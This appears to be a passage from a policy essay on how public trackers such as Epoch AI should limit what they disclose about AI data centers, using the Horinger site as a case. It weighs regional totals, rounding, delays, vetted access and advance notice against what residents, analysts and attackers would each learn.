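The table shows what three kinds of reader would still learn about Horinger if Epoch applied each limit on its own. The attacker in the table has no satellites, because a state with satellites would lose almost no information under any of the limits.

| Limit | Resident | Policy analyst | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional totals only | Nothing about this site | Roughly how much compute the region has | That the region has AI data centers |
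| Rounded numbers | Nearly everything | Nearly everything | Nearly everything |
| Six-month delay | What had been built by spring | An outdated capacity figure | Everything useful, since buildings don't move |
| No site plans or labelled images | Size and progress | The same figures, with less evidence | The location, but not which equipment is which |
| Vetted users only | Nothing | Everything, if accepted | Nothing, unless someone leaks it |
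| Advance notice to the owner | Everything, slightly later | Better figures or fewer clues | Everything, but the owner has had time to prepare |

Residents lose the most when trackers publish only regional totals, because they want to know about one particular site. Regional totals also hide less than they seem to when a region has few sites. If Horinger were the only listed site in Inner Mongolia, the regional total would be Horinger's capacity. Even with several sites, a total that jumped by 40,000 H100e in August 2026 would show that a large building had just opened.

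Rounding the figures would barely help. It would turn 170 MW of IT power into 200 MW and a cost of $6.4 billion into $6 billion, which are small changes compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Readers could also undo some of the rounding by combining the two figures. A power figure rounded to 200 MW could mean 150 to 250 MW. But Epoch AI assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a cost rounded to $6 billion implies 145 to 171 MW. Only 150 to 171 MW fits both figures.

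Rounding makes more sense when an owner has announced an exact number of chips. Anyone could identify Frontier, an American government supercomputer, by searching for its chip count of 37,632, whereas "about 40,000" could describe many machines. Making machines harder to identify was probably the main benefit of rounding in the older dataset, where Epoch was trying to hide which announcements it had used.

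Delaying publication would badly mislead analysts. Epoch published its Horinger study on November 6, 2026. With a six-month delay, readers would have seen Epoch's early May estimate of 19,000 H100e, less than a quarter of the 81,000 it estimated by August. With a three-month delay, they would have seen 41,000. Either delay would barely hinder an attacker, unless the entry revealed something temporary, such as a gap in a fence during construction.

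Withholding site plans would hurt honest readers much less. Epoch's calculations need the number, type and size of the cooling units, which it could list without showing where each one stands. Readers would lose the labelled pictures that let them check the work. An analyst who doubted the count could still buy an image, but a student or a local reporter might not be able to afford one. Epoch could limit the loss by publishing pictures that show construction progress and leaving out close-ups of power equipment. It also sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to work out when a site is operating. Those are harder for other people to get than satellite pictures, so they deserve more caution.

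If only vetted users can see the full data, somebody has to choose them. A university researcher in Washington would probably get access to the Horinger file, and a resident of the district almost certainly wouldn't. The data also becomes harder to protect as more people receive it. If each of 20 researchers had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about one in three.

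Computer security researchers often give a company advance notice of a flaw so that it has time to fix the problem before they publish. A data center owner could use such notice to correct a mistake or improve its security. But Huawei could also use it to cover the fans that show which buildings are running, or to ask the local government to take down a notice it has posted, and a smuggler could use it to move the chips. Advance notice therefore makes sense when a tracker has found a security weakness, but not when it is checking the owner's claims, and the owner should not get a veto over publication in either case.

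For Horinger, the best compromise is probably to publish the name, capacity and dates promptly, but share detailed site plans and any sensitive documents only with vetted researchers. This would leave the location public, but hiding it would remove most of what makes the entry useful to residents, and an attacker could still look it up in a commercial directory.

### Why a release is hard to take back

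A tracker can publish withheld information later, but it can't reliably retract what it has already published. For example, the license described in Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) lets anyone copy and redistribute the database's spreadsheet with credit, and Epoch can't withdraw that permission from people who already have a copy.

Many copies of Epoch's data exist. GDELT Cloud's *AI Compute (Epoch AI)* describes a service that has loaded Epoch's datasets onto its own system and links them to news about the same companies. Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists Epoch's data, including locations and operators, as the starting point for another tracker, which adds records of government approvals. If Epoch deleted every address, these services could keep their copies. Deleting a single site might be worse than leaving it in, because anyone who compared the new spreadsheet with an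 old one would see which site Epoch wanted to hide.

Epoch has kept more control over its high-resolution photographs because it licenses them from satellite companies and its open license doesn't cover them. When Globaia built a map from Epoch's data, it left those photographs out and made its own overhead view of each site from free European images. Their pixels are ten meters across, which is sharp enough to show the halls and the substation. So Epoch could still limit its most detailed pictures, but anyone who knows a site's location can get a rough one.

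Trackers should be most careful with facts about buildings, even though chip counts attract more political argument. An address or the layout of a substation can stay accurate for decades, so old copies can still do harm, while an old copy of a chip count does little.

### Who still knows if trackers keep quiet?

Opponents of self-restraint argue that if trackers withheld details, only the public would lose information. Intelligence services would still have their satellites, and companies that can afford SemiAnalysis's data center model would still have it. If the free trackers published only national totals, a town council would lose the site-by-site comparisons that a bank could still make.

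This is a convincing argument against withholding names and capacity, because the rivals critics worry about would mostly know them anyway. A public estimate is also easier to correct, because outsiders can look at the evidence. A client who pays for a private estimate may never learn that another analyst disagrees.

The argument is much weaker for site plans, because a lone saboteur is unlikely to have their own labelled pictures. Trackers also can't justify publishing information just because someone else already has it. For example, a security contractor knows when the guards at a data center change shifts, but that doesn't make it reasonable to publish the schedule.
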